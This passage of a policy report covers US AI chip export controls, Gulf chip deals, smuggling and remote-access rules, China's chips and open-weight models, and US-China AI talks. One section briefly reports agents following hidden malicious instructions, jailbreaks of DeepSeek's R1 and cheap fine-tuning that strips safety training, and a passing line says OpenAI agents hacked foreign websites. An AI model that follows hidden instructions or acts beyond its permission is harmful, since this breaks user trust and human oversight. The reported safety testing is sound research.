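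| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, the UK | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Small orders freely, larger ones up to a cap |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran | Already barred |

A company in the middle group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Each country in the group also had a cap of 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, which would double if the country's government signed an agreement with the United States.

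These caps were generous if the aim was to keep middle-group countries from training dangerous models. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,700 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training, in about 17 days. A country that used its whole allowance of 50,000 on one project could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. The caps make more sense as a way to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, which is how the Carnegie Endowment describes the rule's purpose.

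Data-centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported regularly on their operations. The large cloud providers could place up to a quarter of their AI chips in the middle group, with at most 7 per cent in any one country. American providers also had to keep most of their chips in the United States. An American provider with a million chips could have put 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates, more than the country's basic cap. The rule thus favoured chips controlled by American companies over chips owned by local ones.

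The conditions covered security, reporting and location. They did not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, so a developer in the middle group could have met every condition and still released an unsafe model.

The Carnegie Endowment criticised the rule for offending partners such as India and Israel and for giving countries no clear route into the favoured group. It proposed telling governments that they could move up, without saying which reforms they would need to make. Leaving the reforms unspecified would preserve Washington's bargaining power, but it would give governments less to work towards than the Financial Action Task Force's published action plans do.

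No one found out how the middle group would have responded to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, when it also removed the control on model weights.

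### G42 and the Gulf agreements

The withdrawal left Washington bargaining with one country at a time, as it had already done with the United Arab Emirates over G42. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. It bought chips and also developed AI models, and in 2023 it helped produce Jais, an open-weight model for Arabic. It also had close links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. In January 2024 the chairman of a US congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42.

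By then G42 had begun to reduce its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work fully with both the United States and China. An investment fund linked to G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies signed a binding agreement on security and on who could use the technology, and the US and Emirati governments helped shape its terms. The deal took months to arrange, and the Biden administration never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the Emirati government.

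President Trump announced a much larger arrangement during a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 would build a data-centre campus using up to five gigawatts of power, and American companies would run much of the computing there. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to US rules and to prevent diversion, the transfer of chips to users the US government has not approved.

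Saudi Arabia made a similar agreement through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched the same month. According to news reports, Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

The promised numbers were far larger than the numbers that the Commerce Department approved over the following six months.

| Buyer | Chips | Approximate equivalent in H100s | Position in November 2025 |
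|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 | Already in the country |
| Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 | Licensed in September 2025 |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | Approved |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | Approved |

The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, and the GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation. The conversions are rough and use the same number format as the earlier estimates.

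The US approved more computing power for G42 alone than the diffusion rule would have allowed the whole UAE without a special agreement. If G42 used all 35,000 chips for one training run, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. In the earlier risk test, this much computing power greatly raises c, the chance that a state's developers reach a dangerous capability.

The Commerce Department made the approvals depend on strict security and reporting requirements and is responsible for checking compliance. In 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, covering goods of every kind. American suppliers and cloud companies do some of the checking, but they earn money from the sales. Export licences are confidential, so other governments cannot easily judge the conditions or how well buyers meet them. By contrast, the nuclear regime gave the checking to an international agency,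 and the anti-money-laundering regime publishes its evaluations.

G42's break with Chinese suppliers is still the best evidence that an offer of chips can change an outside developer's behaviour. The company gave up equipment and investments before most of the American chips arrived. Its chief executive announced the change before the Microsoft deal, but the prospect of a deal may have influenced it. As Simmons and Hopkins argued about currency restrictions, a government or company may change early because it plans to sign an agreement.

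G42 changed its choice of partners, but it still used Chinese AI after removing Chinese hardware. In September 2025, it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model built on Qwen, the model family of China's Alibaba. The security conditions did not stop them from publishing a model that anyone could alter.

Whether the deal reduced risk depends largely on what G42 would have bought otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.02 without American chips and the chance of serious harm is 0.20, which makes the risk 0.004. The chips raise c to 0.10, while the security conditions lower the chance of harm to 0.15 by preventing theft and diversion, so the risk rises to 0.015. But if Chinese suppliers would have brought c to 0.08 anyway, with the chance of harm still at 0.20, the risk without the deal would have been 0.016, slightly higher than with it. Supporters'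 case for the Gulf agreements therefore depends on China having had enough good chips to spare, which was doubtful in 2025. A duty to test models before release would make their case less dependent on that assumption.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Seven months after the Gulf announcements, the United States started to build a group of countries around the AI supply chain. Officials signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025). The first partners were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. VOA reported that the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure, and that it did not aim to isolate any country. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined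 early in 2026.

Ten participants then signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out a "common understanding" of what the signatories want to protect: sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge as well as goods, and the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories call protecting these a shared endeavour and support cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. The declaration creates no penalties or inspectorate.

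The declaration also places no duty on how developers build or test models, so a country could follow it faithfully while its laboratories did no safety testing. The nearest passage concerns sensitive technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks to the participants' security. That would cover a stolen model and might cover one that a criminal used for an attack. It probably would not cover an accident with a model that its own developer was using lawfully.

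The signatories also plan working groups, and the State Department has proposed five. One would cover AI security and resilience and could in principle take up testing. Another would promote "pro-innovation policy frameworks", a phrase governments tend to use when they want lighter regulation.

Better protection against theft would still reduce the risk from outside developers, but the ten signatories did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which host ASML and TSMC, two companies in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands was due to sign a week later, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to A News, which cited the Financial Times. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI.

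Membership does not guarantee chips either. On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department announced new export rules that require a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the group's founders. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the deal involves only approved companies. Holland & Knight also expects immediate disruption for Israeli firms that design advanced chips, unless they already have approval. The ozone treaty worked partly because its members could trade with one another, whereas Pax Silica's members have accepted a common aim without getting an equivalent right to trade.

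### Smuggled chips

Washington has reason to worry about chip diversion, even among its partners. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, nearly three times the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would have let a typical middle-group country import over three years. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

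Authorities have caught some large shipments. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which may have contained restricted chips. That December, American prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over the export, or attempted export, of at least $160 million worth of H100s and similar chips. The authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the Houston case involved around 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. If that estimate is even roughly right, most smuggled chips get through.

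Tighter export rules in one region have tended to move chip smuggling to another. The United States added licence requirements for chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to prevent diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would move smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America. The November 2026 rule covers four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

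For an agreement that relied on counting chips, these figures matter more than any single case. Suppose an inspector believes a country has 5,000 chips, but smugglers have brought in another 5,000. The inspector will then estimate that a prohibited training run would take twice as long as it actually would.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without importing any. A data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips legally and rent them to a customer in China over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as sales to China fell. Some of those chips probably entered China later, but Chinese customers could use many of them remotely.

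American law had allowed remote access to advanced AI chips, or at least had not clearly banned it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate.

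The administration then went ahead without the new law. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it gives "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Using an intermediary or spreading the work across linked sites does not avoid the requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed can come under the rule if their operator starts serving such a company.

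The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would need 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The limit is low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model on one rented cluster, but not from training a smaller model that might still be dangerous.

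Data centres must find out who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter must presume that it serves a prohibited customer, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Operators that already rent more than the threshold to restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the rule has no results yet.

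The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may restrict their imports or downgrade their status under the export rules. This comes closer to grading states than anything in the diffusion rule, but a country has no published standard to meet and no set procedure for getting off the list.

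This kind of pressure can change local law. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips. In November 2026, shortly before the new rule appeared, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Such a register would be useful to a future AI agreement, whatever Malaysia's reason for creating it.

The rule has two weaknesses as a way to reduce the danger from AI. First, it depends on a customer's nationality, so a reckless laboratory from a country that is not under an embargo can rent as many chips as it can afford. Second, it discourages renting, even though a supplier can cut off a customer who rents chips more easily than one who owns them. Chinese companies that can no longer rent have more reason to smuggle chips or buy Chinese ones. The administration would answer that operators in Southeast Asia were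 not watching for dangerous training and had no duty to do so. That is a fair objection to how renting worked before November 2026, but requiring supervision could also have met it. Because the department will review licence applications case by case, it could still approve rentals on the condition that they are supervised.

### Whether other governments can trust the offer

Washington has changed its chip policy so often that a government considering a deal has to ask how long the terms will last. The administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025 and expanded its trade blacklist to affiliates of listed companies in September. In November it suspended that expansion for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In January 2026 it agreed to consider allowing sales to China of the H200, a chip better than the H100 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises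 License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). By November it was restricting what Chinese companies could rent.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the department now considers renting to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023, despite its earlier advice. The government was divided over the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of that division.

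A small model shows why this matters. Suppose a country must spend 4 now to replace its Chinese equipment, and American chips are then worth 2 a year for up to five years. Each year the offer survives with probability s, and once withdrawn it does not return. The expected benefit is

2 × (s + s² + s³ + s⁴ + s⁵)

With s = 0.9 this comes to about 7.4, so the country accepts, but with s = 0.6 it is only 2.8, and the country keeps its Chinese equipment. The break-even point is s = 0.71, approximately. The numbers are invented, but the pattern applies to any deal in which the buyer meets the conditions first, as G42 did.

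Policy changes that favour buyers can also make governments less willing to accept later conditions. When the administration dropped the diffusion rule, even governments that had made no concessions escaped its caps, so they may wait the next time Washington sets conditions. The threat of losing chips also deters misconduct only if a country expects to keep them as long as it follows the rules. If it could lose its supply anyway because Washington changed its policy, compliance gives it less protection.

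On 20 November 2026, a day after the new rule took effect, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He then said they could, but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on them, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He had not told his staff about the idea. Only Congress can impose taxes, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes, and a White House summary did not explain how the policy would work.

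Trump's proposal to tax data centres that American companies run abroad may never take effect, but it contradicts the policy of the same week. The new export rule makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to take chips to Southeast Asia and Brazil, and the Abu Dhabi campus also depends on American companies. If American companies built only at home, host countries would have to buy chips for their own firms, buy from China or go without. A data centre run by an American company gives Washington more control than any other way of supplying a foreign country with computing.

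The main argument for keeping conditional access is that the alternatives also have serious drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment expects that removing most controls would allow large-scale smuggling to continue and give up leverage over countries that the United States and China both court. Refusing chips to nearly everyone would anger allies and encourage buyers to turn to China. But Carnegie doubts that American officials have the staff to negotiate dozens of separate deals, and it warns that they might trade chips for minor concessions, such as larger soybean purchases. It prefers a simpler version of the three groups. General rules would also be harder to bargain away than individual licences, so an administration that wanted safety conditions would do better to attach them to general rules.

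### Pooling compute between the United States and China

Countries that distrust both suppliers could combine their resources. The European Union has gone furthest toward this. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, for researchers and companies across the Union to use. A wider group might include Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil.

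The main attraction of pooling chips is scale. Suppose ten countries have 10,000 H100s each. Any one of them would need about 289 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, by which time better models would probably have appeared elsewhere. With all 100,000 chips in one place, the group could do it in 29 days. It could also negotiate as a bloc with Nvidia and the US government, and a sudden change in American policy would be harder to impose on ten governments than on one.

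The members would still depend on the same supply chain. Nvidia designs the chips, so the United States could refuse to license them. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could bargain, because American companies need their lithography machines, chemicals and memory. But withholding these would hurt those countries' own exporters and stop the supply of chips to the pool. Members would also have to agree on who hosts the cluster, because the host could seize it in a dispute.

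Pooling could make the world more dangerous by creating a frontier developer where none existed. It could also make safety rules easier to apply, because inspectors would watch one large site instead of ten national ones, and the founders could write testing requirements into the agreement before anyone installed a chip. Smaller countries would then have a say in the rules, which they lack under both the American deals and the MIRI council of two. The pool would help most if its members also applied those rules to their private developers. If members let companies use the cluster without following the rules, the pool would be a compute haven backed by ten governments and, like the rival trading bloc in the ozone model, would give other countries less reason to join a stricter agreement.

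## China as a state with its own chips and frontier models

The older regimes drew in outsiders that needed something from the members, such as trade, money or reactors. In AI, China needs less from other countries than any other likely outsider. It has companies close to the frontier, factories that make AI chips and a home market large enough to support both. Many of its developers also publish their model weights, so people abroad can run the models whether or not their own governments have joined an agreement.

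Which developers count as outsiders depends on who makes the agreement. American laboratories lead the field, and OpenAI's agents hacked foreign websites in 2026, so Chinese officials could reasonably see American companies as the main outside risk. But if the United States and its allies agreed on rules without China, Chinese laboratories would be the most capable developers outside the agreement.

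### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C can perform about 780 trillion operations a second, roughly four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H100. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the processors with older lithography machines because it cannot buy ASML's most advanced ones. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States stopped foreign suppliers from selling to China in December 2024.

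Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Kessler and Bessent had an interest in showing that American controls work, but McGuire's comparison also suggests that China is far behind.

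A country can be far behind in total computing power and still have enough to train a dangerous model. If 200,000 Ascend chips ran a single training run at 40 per cent of full speed, the rate assumed earlier for H100s, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days. A tenth as many chips would take about six months. Real runs would take longer if the chips failed often or the software used them poorly.

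Chinese companies have bought few H200s, the best Nvidia chips that American licences allow them. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and linked it to China's effort to build its own chips. Chinese regulators may also have discouraged purchases, as they did in 2025 when they urged companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. If Beijing would turn the chips down, Washington cannot get much in return for offering them.

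Huawei has had few chips to spare for other countries. Kessler expected most or all of its 2025 output to go to Chinese companies. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. That month the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. If Huawei's output grows enough to supply foreign buyers, the states that now accept American conditions will be able to buy from Huawei as well.

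### How far Chinese models trail

At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch combined results from many tests into a single index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each leading American score.

The average gap across many tests may differ from the gap in a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking. It also leaves out models that laboratories use only internally. Part of China's progress may depend on access to American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers to train their own. If that practice explains much of China's progress, American companies could widen the gap by policing their accounts better.

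A seven-month lag mostly delays the risk from developers outside an agreement by the same amount. If an American company builds a model with a dangerous capability in January, a Chinese company might have a similar model by August. The American company can restrict its model to customers it has checked. If the Chinese company publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can get the capability despite those restrictions.

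### Why open weights weaken an agreement

DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model of December 2024, shows how such models slip under compute thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

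The MIRI draft would have banned that run, but its total compute was a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which retraining a model on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes. Qi and colleagues also succeeded with a closed OpenAI model, because the company let customers retrain it. OpenAI can stop offering retraining, but no one can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

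This limits what China's membership of an agreement could achieve. In the earlier risk test, the rules cut the chance of serious harm from 0.20 to 0.05. Suppose users strip the safeguards from so many published models that the rules cut it only to 0.18. Full compliance would then reduce the risk by a tenth, and any help that raised the chance of reaching a dangerous capability (c) by more than about 11 per cent would cancel the benefit. Rules on what developers may publish would matter more than rules on how a published model answers.

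Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, argues that restricting open models can also backfire. He cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud services with AI chips in only 30 countries. American and Chinese providers dominate, and the two countries host nearly as many of these services' regional sites as the rest of the world combined. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only one a government can run on its own machines. If Western states restrict such models, Gomes expects users to turn to unsupervised channels or to suppliers outside Western rules.

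The chip smuggling he cites shows that buyers evade controls. The survey he cites, which found that employees use AI tools their companies have banned, is much weaker evidence that a determined attacker could replace a frontier model that its developer had kept closed. His argument is most convincing for ordinary users in poorer countries, who would have good reason to choose a free Chinese model over no model.

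### Whether export controls slow China or build up its industry

Both sides of the dispute over export controls cite DeepSeek. Gomes argues that R1 showed the controls cannot by themselves prevent the development of highly capable models. Supporters of the controls answer that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China that was legal to export until October 2023. V3 is therefore weak evidence of what the later, tighter rules would do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

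Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. President Trump similarly said in November 2026 that if the United States did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But China had begun subsidising its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, so it would probably have sought independence without them.

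Both sides can be right about different periods, because export controls could reduce China's supply of AI chips at first and increase it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls China would import a million AI chips a year and make 200,000 of its own in the first year, with domestic output growing by 30 per cent a year. With controls, it would import none, but domestic output would grow from the same 200,000 by 60 per cent a year.

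| Years since controls began | New chips that year, no controls | New chips that year, with controls | Total so far, no controls | Total so far, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million | 0.2 million | 1.2 million | 0.2 million |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 0.8 million | 5.2 million | 1.9 million |
| 5 | 1.7 million | 2.1 million | 8.6 million | 5.3 million |
| 7 | 2.3 million | 5.4 million | 12.8 million | 14.0 million |

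In this example, the controls reduce China's yearly supply of chips for about five years and its total stock for about seven. If the most dangerous models arrive within that time, the controls help. If they arrive later, China has more chips than it would have had without the controls, and other governments have lost the option of withholding supplies. The result depends on the growth rates, and Huawei might not sustain 60 per cent growth without better lithography machines and more memory. Smuggled and rented chips would also make the early gap smaller than the table shows.

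China can also retaliate. It supplies metals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium, and its suspension of a ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that month over the latest American curbs.

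### What China and its companies have promised

In November 2023 China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate, but they took on no specific duties. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went slightly further, agreeing in a ministerial statement to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement. In 2025 it signed the closing statement of the Paris summit, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

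Companies made more specific promises at Seoul. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company was to define the level of risk it would find intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate pledge through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and disclose more about safety, but they did not promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks were too high.

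Zhipu had not published a framework when the Paris deadline passed, and neither had several signatories from other countries. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, published the best-known Chinese framework in July 2025. Neither organisation had made the Seoul commitments. The framework calls for tests of extreme risks before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested recent models from several countries and reported that none had crossed its "red lines", the levels of danger it considered unacceptable.

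GCSP adds that TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for advanced models near 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. These frameworks are mostly guidance. China's binding 2023 rules require security assessments of some AI services, but they focus on what chatbots tell the Chinese public and exempt research that developers do not offer to the public. The United States is hardly stricter at the federal level. In an executive order signed in June 2026, Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release.

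### How well Chinese models' safeguards hold

Outside testers have found weak safeguards in models from DeepSeek. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania tried to trick DeepSeek's R1 into answering 50 harmful requests, and it answered all of them. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 did almost as badly, answering 96 per cent, while OpenAI's closed o1-preview answered 26 per cent. R1's Chinese origin is therefore not the only possible explanation for its result.

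The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined a newer version of R1 in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The testing body is part of a government competing with China, so its choice of models and tests deserves scrutiny. But others can repeat its tests of DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes the weights.

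DeepSeek began to disclose more about safety in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 with details of its own safety tests. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese pledge nine months earlier, but *Nature*'s news report said that the team had added safety information in response to reviewers' comments. Peer review is therefore a better explanation than the pledge. A comparison of companies also suggests that pledges may have little effect. In its safety index of summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave an F to both Zhipu, which had signed at Seoul, and DeepSeek, which had not. The index relies heavily on public information, so it may penalise companies for saying little about work they have done.

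This evidence shows no clear improvement in Chinese models' safety from the commitments. They may have helped in less visible ways, such as by giving safety staff an argument to use inside their companies. But a signature alone would justify only a small increase in q, the chance of compliance in the risk test.

### The talks of September and November 2026

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contact on AI resumed under Trump in 2026. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported on talks held just before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

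That visit produced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

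Bessent still described the incident channel as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them. Neither government has since announced that the channel is working.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. The public knows this mainly from Bessent, who told CNBC both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second wording would allow a drone to choose a minor target by itself. China's official account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that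 Xi had asked for cooperation to keep AI "under human control", but did not mention the armed forces in that passage.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Human involvement could become a formality even if a government meant to comply. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

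On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to WGCU, he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. As of early December neither government had published any details. The announcement still marks a change for Trump, who had told Asia-Pacific leaders a day earlier that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. He seems more willing to accept limits he negotiates directly with Xi than limits set by a larger group.

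The agreements came the same week as new American limits on the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Bessent said competition would continue regardless, and that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two governments have so far agreed to discuss shared dangers, but neither has accepted any limit on what its developers build.

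### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Eight states joined the 29 original signatories at the end of July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Iran, South Africa and Kenya, but no members of the G7 or the EU.

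The agreement imposes few obligations on its members. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, describes its articles. Any state may apply, and there are no conditions for admission. Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and must give at least a year's notice to leave. The organisation may accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and the organisation's tasks include training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development.

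None of this requires members to license laboratories, test models or accept inspectors. But WAICO's purposes include addressing AI risks, and its council could later adopt rules. The council tries to decide by consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, if two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories became members, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 of those could pass a decision. Countries that disagreed might leave or ignore the result, but the voting rule makes it harder for one or a few states to block decisions, as the United States and a few others did in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

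The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China was the first state to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, lists 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it lists the same date for Russia's own decree and does not name a third state that has ratified. Magliveras warns that the low threshold could leave the organisation with very few members at first, and with only three members, two could hold a meeting.

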